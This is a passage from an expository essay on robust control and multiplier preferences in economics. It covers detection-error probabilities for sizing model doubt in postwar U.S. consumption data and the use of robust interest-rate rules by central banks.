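which is an ordinary expected utility under the baseline, with utility U put through one more concave function. A concave function penalizes spread, so a household that distrusts its model makes the same choices as one that trusts the model completely and is more averse to risk. Control theorists had already studied this criterion as risk-sensitive control, with a parameter σ = −1/θ, and economists had used it for preferences over time without any thought of misspecification. When θ is large, the value of a plan is approximately its expected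 utility minus its variance divided by 2θ. In the example, saving 1 instead of 0 lowers expected utility by 1 but narrows the gap between the good and the bad outcome from 80 to 72.

A pessimist who was convinced that low income had a 75 percent chance would also save 1. The same saving can therefore come from distrusting even odds, from trusting them but being more risk averse, or from firmly believing in worse odds. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues treat such descriptions as interchangeable because some make the problem easier to solve and others make it easier to interpret.

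The interpretation matters a great deal for choosing θ. If θ measures risk aversion, it is a taste, and a better income model gives no reason to change it. If it measures distrust, a household with a century of reliable data should have a higher θ than one with five years of data. Distrust also gives the formula a use that risk aversion does not suggest. Because V(a) is a minimum over all models, every model Q satisfies

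E_Q[U(a)] ≥ V(a) − θ · D(Q‖P)

This bounds how badly the plan can do when the baseline is wrong, and the bound falls at rate θ as the error grows. If the true chance of low income is 60 percent, the bound for a household that saves 1 is −119.7, and its actual expected utility is −116.2. A lower θ makes the bound start lower and fall more slowly.

### What the axioms imply for Ellsberg's choices

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, describe a family of preferences that includes both versions:

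V(f) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + c(Q) }

The function c sets the opponent's penalty for choosing each model. If the penalty is zero inside a set of models and infinite outside it, the result is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. If it is θ · D(Q‖P), the result is multiplier preferences. If two people have the same utility function and one's penalty is no higher than the other's for any model, that person is at least as averse to uncertainty. Lowering θ therefore never makes anyone less averse to uncertainty.

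Maccheroni and colleagues weaken Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence, under which mixing in a constant act never changes a preference. They require only that swapping one constant act for another, in the same proportion, leave the preference unchanged, so preferences can depend on the size of the stakes. A decision maker with θ = 20 values the earlier bet on a fair coin, which gains 40 or loses 20, at −7.1 and refuses it. The same decision maker accepts a one-in-ten chance of playing that bet, which amounts to gaining 4 or losing 2 and is worth 0.78. A maxmin decision maker who refuses the full bet also refuses the small one.

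In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) added Savage's sure-thing principle and a technical continuity condition to the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues. He showed that these axioms, none of which refers to relative entropy, hold exactly when the preferences have the multiplier form, provided that at least three separate events matter to the decision maker.

The proof shows where relative entropy comes from. The sure-thing principle implies that the decision maker ranks acts by the expected value of some function φ of utility, under a single baseline. The other axioms imply that adding the same amount of utility in every state never changes a ranking. Among increasing, concave functions, essentially only the straight line and −e^(−U/θ) have this property. The straight line gives expected utility, and the exponential gives the same formula as the opponent's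 problem. With any other measure of distance in the cost function, the preferences would violate the sure-thing principle.

That result is awkward because the common choices from Ellsberg's 90-ball urn violate the sure-thing principle. If the states of the world are red, black and yellow, someone with multiplier preferences ranks every bet by its baseline probability of winning, so they cannot make both of those choices. As long as all the uncertainty is of this kind, no set of choices can distinguish them from an expected-utility maximizer.

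Strzalecki does obtain ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's two-urn example, where one urn is half red and half black and the other is an unknown mix. Under multiplier preferences, the decision maker evaluates known odds with ordinary utility and applies the extra concave function only to unknown odds, so they prefer to bet on the known urn. If θ equals the gain in utility from winning, a bet on the unknown urn is worth as much as a known 38 percent chance of winning. Strzalecki suggests measuring θ from such choices. An experimenter would first find the sure sum a person values as much as the known bet, which reveals their utility function, and then the sure sum they value as much as the unknown bet, which reveals θ.

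The same approach can reproduce the choices from the 90-ball urn if we treat the number of black balls as the unknown state, and the draw from an urn with that number as a lottery with known odds. If the baseline makes every number from 0 to 60 equally likely and θ again equals the gain from winning, a bet on black is worth as much as a known 31 percent chance of winning. This is less than the one third chance for red, so Ellsberg's choices follow. Whether multiplier preferences reproduce those choices depends on which odds the modeller treats as known. The household's problem contains no lotteries with known odds, so its saving cannot reveal ambiguity aversion.

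Multiplier preferences also start from a single baseline. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, allow several candidate baselines, such as one income model with permanent shocks and another in which shocks fade. The opponent's penalty grows with the distance between its chosen model and the nearest candidate. If the penalty weight is infinite, the rule becomes maxmin over the candidates, and with a single candidate it reduces to multiplier preferences. Anyone who uses this rule has to choose both a list of candidates and a penalty weight.

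### Why saving does not reveal θ

Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini proved that, in their model, economists cannot infer θ from how much households save, because a change in the discount factor can exactly offset the effect of a change in θ on saving.

The reason is easiest to see without habits. Let μ = b − c, which is proportional to marginal utility. If βR = 1 and the household trusts its baseline, its best plan makes μ change only by a random shock of size ν each quarter, with no drift. Now suppose that a distrustful household follows the same plan. Apart from a constant, its value is −Ωμ² with Ω = R/(R − 1), and the opponent picks the shift v that minimizes

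−Ω(μ + νv)² + θv²/2

The solution is v = 2Ωνμ/(θ − 2Ων²). Under the worst-case model, μ is then expected to grow by a factor of θ/(θ − 2Ων²) each quarter, because the household fears that consumption will fall short. This fear would normally make it save more. But a household also weighs future marginal utility by its discount factor, and the two effects cancel if the discount factor is

β̂ = 1/R − 2ν²/(θ(R − 1))

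With this β̂, the distrustful household has no reason to depart from the trusting household's plan. This holds only if θ exceeds 2Ωv². Below that, the opponent gains more from a larger distortion than it loses to the penalty, so the worst case has no limit. The papers on this household penalize v² instead of relative entropy, so their θ is half the one used here and their formula lacks the 2.

A small change in the discount factor is enough to hide the distrust completely. In a numerical version of the model without habits, Hansen and Sargent use a β of 0.9971, a ν of about 4.38 and an entropy penalty equivalent to a θ of 10 million. The formula then gives a β̂ of 0.9958, so the household discounts the future by about 1.7 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent. A θ of 10 million is neither high nor low in itself, because θ is measured in units of utility and doubles if the utility function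 is doubled.

If the distrustful household keeps a β of 0.9971, it saves as much as a trusting household whose β is 0.99953, which is a discount rate of about 0.2 percent a year. At a fixed discount factor, distrust raises saving as more patience would, so a distrustful household has to be less patient than a trusting one to save the same amount. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* extends this to an economy of many consumers who differ in both distrust and patience but all make the same consumption and saving choices.

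Hansen, Sargent and Wang describe a ridge in the likelihood of the consumption and investment data, a line of pairs of θ and β that fit equally well. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these pairs. Christensen finds a related problem in a broader class of models, where economists cannot recover both the household's baseline model and its preferences, even if they know its worst-case model completely. They have to assume the baseline before they can estimate the rest.

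Asset prices do differ along the ridge. A household that fears a low income puts a higher value on assets that pay off when income is low and demands a higher return on assets that do badly then. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini therefore estimated the other parameters from consumption and investment, then chose the pair of θ and β that matched the reward for risk in asset markets. But the model was meant to explain that reward, so the match can't also serve as evidence for the model. A low enough θ might produce a high reward for risk however unreasonable the fear behind it. To judge whether a given θ is reasonable, economists needed evidence other than saving and asset prices, and Hansen, Sargent and Wang looked at how easily a sample of data would show that the worst-case model is false.

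## Postwar consumption: sizing the set by detection-error probabilities

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, explain why the limits of the data are a sensible guide to θ. Under rational expectations, the usual assumption in macroeconomics, the people inside a model know the true probabilities because they would eventually notice and correct any mistake. This assumes they have an endless history to learn from, while the economists who estimate the model have a few decades of data and often cannot tell which version of it is right. Anderson and colleagues give the people in the model a finite record too. These people then have roughly the doubts an economist would have, and they want decisions that work well under every model that is hard to tell from their own.

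Anderson and colleagues offer this as a practical way to specify the set that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory leaves open. The detection-error probability p measures how hard two models are to tell apart. It is the average chance that a statistical test on the available data picks the wrong one. Hansen and colleagues applied the method to the household's income model in 2002 and credited it to an earlier draft by Anderson and colleagues. The best-known application is *Doubts or Variability?* by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), which studies American consumption after the Second World War. A QuantEcon online lecture with the same title works through the paper with code.

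### From θ to an error rate

The model has one consumer who stands for the whole economy and whose utility in each quarter is the logarithm of consumption. Under the baseline, log consumption c follows a random walk with drift:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + μ + σεₜ₊₁

The shock ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates, from 235 quarters between 1948 and 2006, are μ = 0.00495 and σ = 0.005, so consumption grows by about 2 percent a year and the typical quarterly surprise is half a percent. The discount factor β is 0.995.

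To choose θ, Barillas and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Pick a trial value of θ.
2. Find the worst-case model for that θ.
3. Simulate many histories of 235 quarters from the baseline. For each one, calculate how probable it is under the baseline and under the worst-case model, and count how often the worst-case model makes it more probable. This share is the first error rate, p_A. Then simulate histories from the worst-case model and count how often the baseline makes them more probable, which gives the second error rate, p_B.
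4. Average the two: p = ½(p_A + p_B).
5. If p is above the chosen level, lower θ, which makes the worst case easier to detect. If p is below it, raise θ. Repeat until p reaches the level.

If θ is infinite, the two models are identical, so the test does no better than chance and p is 0.5. As θ falls, p falls towards 0.

The second step is easy here. A shock of one standard deviation raises log consumption by σ for good, which raises total discounted utility by σ/(1 − β). The exponential tilt from the household's problem then leaves the shock normal with the same standard deviation but moves its mean from 0 to

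w = −σ / ((1 − β)θ)

With these estimates σ/(1 − β) is exactly 1, so w is simply −1/θ.

The third step takes a lot of computing. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, reports that each error rate took 100,000 or 500,000 simulated histories, so a single value of p took up to a million. He proves that a formula can replace these simulations when the value of the future is linear in normal shocks, and credits Edouard Djeutem with noticing the formula first, in 2014.

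### The closed form

For a single quarter, the log of the likelihood ratio of the worst-case model to the baseline is

ln[ e^(−(ε − w)²/2) / e^(−ε²/2) ] = wε − w²/2

Adding this up over T independent quarters gives the total evidence for the worst-case model:

L = w Σₜ εₜ − Tw²/2

If the baseline is true, the sum of the shocks has mean 0 and variance T, so L is normal with mean −Tw²/2 and standard deviation |w|√T. The test goes wrong when L is positive, which requires L to land (Tw²/2)/(|w|√T) = |w|√T/2 standard deviations above its mean. If the worst-case model is true, every shock has mean w, so L has mean +Tw²/2 and the same standard deviation, and the test goes wrong when L is negative. The two error rates are equal, and their average is

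p = Φ(−|w|√T / 2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

For p = 0.10, |w|√T/2 has to be 1.28, because a normal variable falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean 10 percent of the time. With T = 235, |w| = 2 × 1.28/15.3 = 0.167, so w is −0.167 and θ is 5.98. The consumer fears that the average shock is a sixth of a standard deviation worse than the baseline implies. Growth would then be 1.65 percent a year instead of 1.98 percent. The shortfall is less than a tenth of a percentage point per quarter, but after 235 quarters it would leave consumption about 18 percent lower.

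The relative entropy of this shift is 0.014 a quarter, or 3.3 over the sample, which corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of whichever model is true. But the standard deviation of the log evidence is 2.6, so the evidence favours the wrong model in one sample out of ten. Relative entropy measures the average strength of the evidence, while p also depends on how much that strength varies by chance.

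Okubo extends the formula to models in which shocks have slowly fading effects on growth, or in which individuals face their own income shocks. For a much wider class of models, Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound on p. With a constant shift, the bound is ½e^(−w²T/8), which is 22 percent in the example. The true figure is 10 percent, so the bound is loose, but it shows that detection errors fall exponentially with the length of the sample, at a rate that depends only on the size of the shift. The same shift also raises the reward that investors demand for risk. Anderson and colleagues use this link to explain why, in earlier papers, p predicted the contribution of model doubt to asset prices almost regardless of the other details of the model.

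### Doubt in place of risk aversion

American shares returned 2.27 percent a quarter over the sample period and safe assets 0.32 percent, and the standard deviation of the difference was 7.67 percent. The Sharpe ratio, which measures the reward for risk, was therefore 1.95/7.67, or about 0.25. A model of consumption implies a maximum for this ratio. The Hansen–Jagannathan bound expresses the same limit as a minimum on how much the consumer's valuation of future payoffs must vary. For a consumer with log utility who trusts the baseline, the maximum is about σ, or 0.005, which is a fiftieth of the observed ratio.

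Thomas Tallarini showed in 2000 that a model with a sufficiently risk-averse consumer could match both the reward for risk and the low return on safe assets, but the random-walk version needed a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of about 50. A person with a γ of 34 would permanently give up 8 percent of their consumption to avoid a coin toss that would permanently raise or lower it by 10 percent, while a person with log utility, whose γ is 1, would give up 0.5 percent. Robert Lucas objected in 2003 that nobody had found coefficients of 50 or 100 in how people diversify portfolios, choose insurance deductibles, accept risky jobs or buy lottery tickets.

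Barillas and colleagues answer that Tallarini's high γ can be read as distrust of the model, since the two are as interchangeable here as they were for the household. The coefficient equivalent to a given θ is

γ = 1 + 1/((1 − β)θ)

The θ of 5.98 that produces p = 0.10 gives a γ of 34.4. On this reading the consumer has log utility and behaves quite normally towards coin tosses, and the apparent risk aversion is fear of a slightly lower growth rate. This explains why people seem much less risk averse in lotteries, whose odds are public. It is less clear that it explains the similar evidence from portfolios and risky jobs, because the odds there are unknown and a consumer with such doubts should be cautious about them too.

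The next table gives the equivalent γ for several values of p. The second-to-last column is for a second model of consumption, in which shocks fade, and the last column is for the highest reward for risk that the random-walk model allows.

| p | Worst-case growth a year | γ, random walk | γ, fading shocks | Highest reward for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.91% | 8 | 34 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 1.76% | 23 | 110 | 0.12 |
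| 0.10 | 1.65% | 34 | 168 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 1.55% | 44 | 215 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 1.49% | 50 | 245 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.37% | 62 | 303 | 0.32 |

In the second model, which economists call trend-stationary, log consumption fluctuates around a straight line, and 2 percent of any deviation disappears each quarter. QuantEcon says this model needs a γ of about 75 to match the reward for risk, but QuantEcon's formulas imply about 245. At a γ of 75, the formulas give a highest reward of only 0.08 and a p of 28 percent.

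The figure of 75 comes from the 2009 paper. Okubo notes that Hansen and Sargent's 2008 book *Robustness* gave about 250, using data from almost the same period. He could not confirm 75 with his own formulas and used 250 instead. The correction helps Barillas and colleagues' argument, because a larger difference in γ between two models that match the same prices makes it less sensible to treat γ as a fixed taste.

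### Why p carries over from one model to another

The large difference in γ comes from how long shocks last. In the random-walk model, a one-standard-deviation shock changes total utility by σ/(1 − β) = 1. If the shock fades at 2 percent a quarter, so that a share ρ = 0.98 survives each quarter, it changes total utility by only σ/(1 − ρβ) = 0.2. The opponent therefore gains a fifth as much from each distortion, and at the same θ it distorts a fifth as much.

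In the second model, the same θ of 5.98 gives a shift of only −0.034 and a p of 40 percent, so the consumer worries only about models that are hard to tell from the baseline with 235 quarters of data. To bring p down to 10 percent, θ has to fall to 1.2.

If a researcher holds p fixed instead of θ, both models have the same w, because the closed form contains only w and T. The ceiling on the reward for risk is close to |w| + σ in both, so they imply nearly the same asset prices. Barillas and colleagues present this as a main result, and the table supports it. The two models reach the observed reward at very different values of γ, 50 and 245, but both do so at a p of about 3 percent.

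Worst-case models that are equally hard to detect can do different amounts of harm. The worst-case growth shortfall accumulates indefinitely in the random-walk model, whereas with fading shocks the same w never lowers expected log consumption by more than about 4 percent. By QuantEcon's formulas, removing the consumer's doubts at p = 0.10 is worth as much as an 8.7 percent rise in consumption in the random-walk model and a 1.7 percent rise in the model with fading shocks. Unless the paper measures the cost differently, its abstract goes too far in claiming that a fixed p also leads to virtually identical costs of model uncertainty in the two models.

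Hansen and colleagues compared a household that observes both components of its income with one that observes only the total and has to estimate the components. They expected the second household to demand a higher reward for bearing uncertainty, but they found little difference when they held p equal across the two cases. They kept their original expectation and suspected that p does not properly penalize the extra complexity of the second household's model.

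### What the doubts cost

Lucas had asked how much people would pay to be rid of fluctuations in total consumption. In the random-walk model, replacing the uncertain path with a smooth one that has the same average is worth

βσ² / (2(1 − β)) = 0.0025

to a consumer who trusts the baseline, or as much as a permanent 0.25 percent rise in consumption. Lucas himself had put the figure at about 0.05 percent. The additional amount that a consumer with multiplier preferences would pay to be rid of doubts about the model is γ − 1 times as large, which comes to 8.7 percent at p = 0.10.

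Tallarini's high γ had seemed to show that economic fluctuations greatly reduce welfare, which would be a strong argument for stabilizing the economy. Barillas and colleagues conclude instead that most of the loss comes from not knowing the long-run growth rate, and that smoothing out recessions does not reduce that uncertainty.

This cost depends on choices that the data can't determine. It is proportional to |w|, so it falls to 5.6 percent at p = 0.20 and rises to 11.3 percent at p = 0.05. Under constraint preferences, which do not add back the penalty on the opponent's distortion, it is about 18 percent at p = 0.10 instead of 8.7 percent. Since any γ has an equivalent θ, someone who believes the consumer is very averse to risk can still attribute the whole cost to fluctuations. The value of p indicates whether a fear of misspecification that large would be reasonable, but not whether people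 have it.

### How plausible is an error rate of 3 percent?

Using the published γ values of 50 and 250, at which the models match the reward for risk, Okubo calculates that p is 3.0 percent for the random-walk model and 2.8 percent for the trend-stationary one. His standard errors are 0.5 and 4.9 percentage points. The second is large because the data give only an imprecise estimate of how fast shocks fade, and a small change in that speed greatly alters the worst case. Barillas and colleagues write that plausible values of p bring the model close to the asset-price bound. The random-walk model accounts for about two thirds of the reward for risk when p is 10 percent, and nearly nine tenths when p is 5 percent.

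A p of 3 percent means that the consumer guards against a model that a test on 59 years of data would identify correctly 97 times out of 100. The position looks even weaker because the baseline growth rate is itself an estimate from the same 235 quarters, with a standard error of σ/√T. The worst-case growth rate is σ|w| lower, which is |w|√T standard errors, or 2.6 at a p of 10 percent, 3.3 at 5 percent and 3.8 at 3 percent. A conventional 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2 standard errors from the estimate, which corresponds to a p of 16 percent. QuantEcon describes worst-case growth rates at a p of 5 to 20 percent as lying inside a two-standard-error band or very near it. By its own formulas, that is fair for the upper part of the range but wrong for 5 percent.

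The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. Because the baseline fits the sample's average growth exactly, the data favour it over the worst-case model by e^(Tw²/2) to 1, which is 27 to 1 at p = 0.10 and about 1,200 to 1 at p = 0.03. The detection-error probability is an error rate for samples not yet seen, but the consumer has already seen this sample and chosen the baseline to fit it. A fear of the worst-case model that seems moderate at p = 0.03 therefore seems rather hard to justify given this sample.

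One reason to be more lenient is that the standard error doesn't account for differences in how statisticians and economists put the consumption series together. When QuantEcon rebuilt the series from public data for the same quarters, average growth came out at 0.550 percent a quarter instead of 0.495 percent. That difference comes only from how the series was put together, and it is about two thirds of the shift the consumer fears at p = 0.10.

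The target reward for risk of 0.25 is also uncertain, because it is estimated from 235 quarters of noisy returns. If returns are independent across quarters, its standard error is about 0.07, so the 0.17 that the model produces at p = 0.10 is only a little more than one standard error below the target. Asset prices therefore do not require a p as low as 3 percent, and someone who starts from 10 percent can reasonably attribute the rest of the gap to chance or to something other than doubt. Starting from 10 percent also keeps p independent of the prices that the model has to explain.

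### The threshold and the length of the record

The derivation doesn't determine the choice of 10 percent. It translates between θ and p, and a person has to choose one of them. QuantEcon calls 0.10 a conservative level when it calculates the cost of doubt, but it uses 0.20 to illustrate how hard two growth trends are to tell apart by eye, and 0.03 to show how small the shift in a single quarter is. Significance tests also often use a threshold of 10 or 5 percent, but a significance level is the chance of rejecting a true baseline, whereas p averages that chance with the chance of accepting a false one, and its test puts the dividing line halfway between the two models.

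The equal weights are also a choice, suited to someone who considers the two models equally likely beforehand and both mistakes equally bad. The second assumption is odd for a consumer who wants to avoid disaster, and it means that p does not weight mistakes by their consequences. Those consequences matter only through θ, when the opponent chooses a model. Lowering p from 0.20 to 0.05 nearly doubles the apparent risk aversion, from 23 to 44, and economists could defend either value of p.

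The sample length has a better justification, because people who are supposed to have about as much doubt as an economist should have about as much data. But the sample starts in 1948 because this statistical record does, and Americans were learning about growth before then. Younger consumers have lived through fewer quarters, and consumers of any age could look at earlier decades or at other countries. Monthly data for the same years would not make the estimated growth rate more precise, because the greater noise in each observation would exactly offset the larger number of observations. The precision depends on the number of years covered.

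The next table shows how p and θ change as the record grows from 235 quarters, where p = 0.10. The second column gives p with θ held at 5.98, and the third gives the θ that keeps p at 10 percent.

| Length of record | p if θ stays fixed | Apparent γ if p stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 quarters (15 years) | 26% | 67 |
| 235 quarters (59 years) | 10% | 34 |
| 470 quarters (118 years) | 3.5% | 25 |
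| 940 quarters (235 years) | 0.5% | 18 |

If θ is fixed, the consumer keeps fearing a model even after the data have nearly ruled it out. If p is fixed instead, |w| shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as much data halves the feared shift, and with unlimited data the consumer trusts the baseline completely. A set based on evidence should shrink in this way. But strictly applying a fixed p to postwar America would imply that apparent risk aversion fell by half between 1963 and 2006, and that the reward for risk fell with it. Barillas and colleagues instead give the consumer a constant θ, so p measures the consumer's doubts at the end of the sample and does not update them.

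Anderson and colleagues defend a consumer who never updates. They argue that the rival models are so hard to distinguish that someone who discounts the future will treat misspecification as permanent rather than wait for the evidence. This is not very convincing at a β of 0.995, because a consumer that patient has good reason to plan on learning. Utility more than 235 quarters away still has 31 percent of the total weight, and by then another 235 quarters of data would have reduced p from 10 percent to 3.5 percent.

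The defence works better if the growth rate changes from time to time, because old data are then a poor guide to the present rate and the useful record never gets much longer. But then T should be the time since the last change, which nobody knows, and 235 would be too high. At 60 quarters, the rule with p at 10 percent allows the consumer to fear growth of 1.3 percent a year instead of 1.65 percent. Other economists run the test on a future sample, which turns T into a planning horizon that someone also has to choose.

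## Central banks: robust interest-rate rules and the case against them

Barillas and colleagues use model doubt to explain how consumers and investors behave. Other economists have used it to advise central banks. This is more demanding because a bank that takes the advice will set different interest rates. *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies* (Giordani and Söderlind, 2004) shows what changes when a bank adopts the method in a small model of a kind common in monetary policy research.

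### One robust rule in full

Each quarter the bank sets a short-term interest rate i. It also watches inflation π and the output gap y, the difference between actual output and its normal level. It minimizes

E Σₜ βᵗ (πₜ² + 0.5yₜ² + 0.2iₜ²)

with β = 0.99. The last term means that the bank also dislikes large movements in the interest rate. Two equations describe the economy:

yₜ = Eₜyₜ₊₁ − 0.5(iₜ − Eₜπₜ₊₁) + dₜ

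πₜ = 0.99Eₜπₜ₊₁ + 0.645yₜ + sₜ

People spend less when the interest rate is high relative to the inflation they expect. Firms raise prices faster when output is high or when they expect inflation. Each quarter, the demand shock d and the cost shock s keep 80 percent of their previous size, and each receives a new random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1.

As in the household's problem, an imagined opponent can shift the mean of these disturbances by v, so the set includes models with different coefficients, correlated errors and non-linear effects. But v enters only through the two disturbances, so the bank never doubts the spending and pricing equations themselves. Firms and households share the bank's baseline, loss function and doubts.

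Giordani and Söderlind choose θ so that p is 20 percent in a sample of 150 observations. They consider a bank that cannot bind itself to future actions and decides afresh each quarter. A bank that trusts the baseline sets

i = 3.0d + 1.9s

and one with these doubts sets

i = 3.5d + 2.4s

The bank reacts more strongly because it fears that shocks will last longer than the baseline implies. In a variant with a fixed interest-rate rule and the same p, the demand shock in the worst-case model keeps 86 percent of its size each period instead of 80, the cost shock keeps 82 percent, and each shock feeds slightly into the other. These departures from the baseline are modest, since an estimate of 0.8 from 150 observations has a standard error of about 0.05.

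It is tempting to say that doubt has made the bank tougher on inflation, but the loss function implies otherwise. The bank's decision affects only the current quarter, because the shocks don't depend on it. Raising i by one point lowers y by 0.5 and π by 0.645 × 0.5. Weighing these effects against the cost of moving the rate gives

i = 1.61π + 1.25y

and θ does not appear in this formula. A trusting bank and a doubtful bank therefore react identically to a given level of inflation and output. The difference is in the private sector, where firms that expect cost increases to last raise their prices more at once, and the bank then responds to the higher inflation. Putting the feared persistence from the variant into the equations gives coefficients of 3.5 and 2.3, almost the published ones.

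In this variant, the public's doubts alone raise the variance of inflation by 46 percent and that of output by 3 percent, even though the bank always follows i = 1.5π + 0.5y and the baseline is correct. Giordani and Söderlind suggest that a bank with an accurate model could avoid this by publishing its forecasts.

### What the insurance costs

Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström (2006), in *Methods for Robust Control*, measure how much performance robust policy gives up when the baseline is right. Their model adds consumption habits and has three shocks, and the central bank can commit to a plan. The bank's loss is inflation squared plus 0.5 times the output gap squared plus 0.05 times the interest rate squared. They set p at 20 percent for 200 quarters and compare a bank that sees the current shocks before it decides with one that does not.

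| Bank | Variance of inflation | Variance of interest rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubts | 0.77 | 13.6 | 1.44 |
| Doubts, sees the shocks first | 1.02 | 23.2 | 2.15 |
| Doubts, decides before seeing them | 0.72 | 15.2 | 1.48 |

At the same p, robust policy raises the bank's loss by 49 percent in one case and 2 percent in the other. The timing makes no difference to a bank without doubts. Dennis and colleagues trace the gap to expected future shocks to consumers' preferences, which enter the spending equation directly. The opponent can distort these expectations only when the bank sees the current shocks first. Fixing p therefore does not fix the loss from robustness, much as it did not fix the loss from doubt in the two consumption models.

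In the high-loss case, about two thirds of the extra loss comes from the interest-rate term, because the bank moves its rate far more. Dennis and colleagues do not report how badly the ordinary policy would do under the worst-case model, so it is hard to judge whether the robust policy's protection justifies the extra loss.

### When doubt calls for a stronger response

Before economists brought robust control to monetary policy, the standard advice for an uncertain bank was to do less. It came from an analysis by William Brainard in 1967. Suppose the bank learns that inflation will miss its target by x unless it acts, and that raising the interest rate by r lowers inflation by kr. If it knows k, it sets r = x/k. If k is uncertain, with mean k̄ and variance σ², the policy with the lowest expected squared miss is

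r = x / (k̄ + σ²/k̄)

With k̄ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the bank offsets only 80 percent of the problem, because a larger move would make the outcome more variable.

In *Policymaking under uncertainty*, a 2009 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Barlevy works out what maxmin recommends in the same problem when the bank knows only that k lies in some interval. If every value in the interval is positive, the best response makes the miss equally large at both ends, which gives r = x divided by the midpoint. If the interval includes negative values, the bank isn't sure whether a higher rate lowers inflation or raises it, and the best response is to do nothing. The table applies this to a problem of size 1.

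| Possible values of k | Robust response | Largest possible miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 to 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 to 1.4 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 to 2.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

From the first row to the second, the set grows but the policy stays the same. In the third row the set is slightly larger still, and the bank switches from a full response to none. Near this threshold the two policies have almost the same worst case but very different results in other cases, which Barlevy likens to a tail wagging the dog. The last two rows have narrower intervals than the first, and the bank responds more strongly in one, and less strongly in the other, than it would if it were sure that k = 1.

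Doing nothing is safe in this problem because r multiplies the unknown k, so k has no effect if the bank doesn't move r. That protection disappears in Barlevy's second example, where the bank must offset a shock that keeps an unknown share ρ of its size each period. The bank offsets a fixed share a of the last shock. If the true ρ is higher than a, the misses are large and persistent, because the shock lasts longer. If ρ lies between 0.60 and 0.98, the robust choice of a is 0.90, well above the midpoint of 0.79. Barlevy notes that a bank minimizing its expected loss with symmetric probabilities would also choose a above the midpoint. The strong response therefore comes mostly from the problem itself and only partly from maxmin.

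His third example gives yet another result. The bank must divide the damage from a shock between inflation and output, and doesn't know how much output it has to give up to lower inflation by a point. In the worst case, lowering inflation requires a large loss of output, so the robust bank tolerates more inflation. Enlarging a set makes a decision maker more pessimistic about something in particular, and whether the resulting decision looks bold or timid depends on what that is.

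### General doubt and aimed doubt

So far the set has always held the true model or something near it. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), in *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, test the method on a bank whose model is wrong in a way that it does not understand. They take the case from Thomas Sargent's account of American inflation in the 1970s. Unemployment falls below its normal rate of 5 percent only when inflation exceeds what the public expects:

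U = 5 − (π − Eπ) + shock

The bank's loss rises with U² + π², where U is unemployment and π is inflation. Since the public foresees the bank's intentions, inflation cannot lower unemployment on average, so the best policy is zero inflation. But a bank that takes expectations as given sees a gain from surprise inflation, and it ends up with 5 percent inflation and 5 percent unemployment.

The bank in the simulations doesn't know this equation. It repeatedly estimates a simpler one, U = g₀ + g₁π, giving more weight to recent data, and it doesn't see that its own behaviour affects the estimates. Inflation climbs towards 5 percent as the bank tries to exploit the estimated trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Then a run of shocks makes the trade-off seem to vanish, the bank brings inflation down, and the process starts again.

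Tetlow and von zur Muehlen compare several ways for the bank to allow for doubt about its estimates. One is Bayesian and uses the estimates' standard errors, as Brainard would. Another, from Hansen and Sargent, allows for general doubt by letting an opponent add an error ω to unemployment, subject to a penalty of θω². A third limits doubt to g₀ and g₁ and guards against any values within some number of standard errors of the average estimate. Each simulation runs for 4,000 periods after a start-up phase, and the table gives the average loss relative to a bank that ignores its doubts.

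| Bank's treatment of doubt | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.00 |
| Bayesian | 1.07 |
| General doubt, θ = 6 | 1.03 |
| General doubt, θ = 1.1 | 1.64 |
| General doubt, θ = 1.01 | 2.52 |
| Coefficients within 0.2 standard errors | 1.10 |
| Coefficients within 2 standard errors | 0.90 |
| For comparison: commitment to zero inflation | 0.77 |

General doubt does harm at every strength. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen call it "too potent for the disease of misspecification". If unemployment would be A without the error, the opponent chooses the error ω to maximize (A + ω)² − θω², which gives A² × θ/(θ − 1). The bank therefore behaves as if it minded unemployment θ/(θ − 1) times as much, or 11 times as much when θ is 1.1. Its original mistake was to use inflation to reduce unemployment, and general doubt leads it to do this more. With the estimates that prevail at 5 percent inflation,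 it would aim for 9.2 percent.

Aimed doubt works because it applies to the slope g₁, the estimate that misleads the bank. An interval of two standard errors around the estimate may well include slopes of zero or above, so when inflation is above zero, the worst case is that more inflation does not reduce unemployment. The bank then stops trying to lower unemployment through inflation, and inflation averages about zero, though it is volatile. An interval of 0.2 standard errors excludes those slopes, and inflation creeps up. Here the larger set gives the better policy.

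However, the paper assumes far more general doubt than detection-error probabilities would allow. With θ = 1.1 and the same estimates, the feared error is over 8 points of unemployment, while the shocks in the model have a standard deviation of 0.3. Even at θ = 6, the error is about one point, which the bank could detect with a year of data. A detection-error probability p of 10 percent over 235 quarters would permit an error of about 0.05 points, which implies a θ of about 100 and an extra weight of 1 percent on unemployment. A set sized this way would have been almost harmless but also useless, because the bank would have made the same mistake as before.

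The 10 percent gain from the aimed set comes from one artificial economy. The researchers also knew where the error was when they aimed the set, whereas a real bank would have to guess. The result still seriously challenges the idea that one number can settle the matter, because the choice of what to doubt affected the outcome more than the amount of doubt did.

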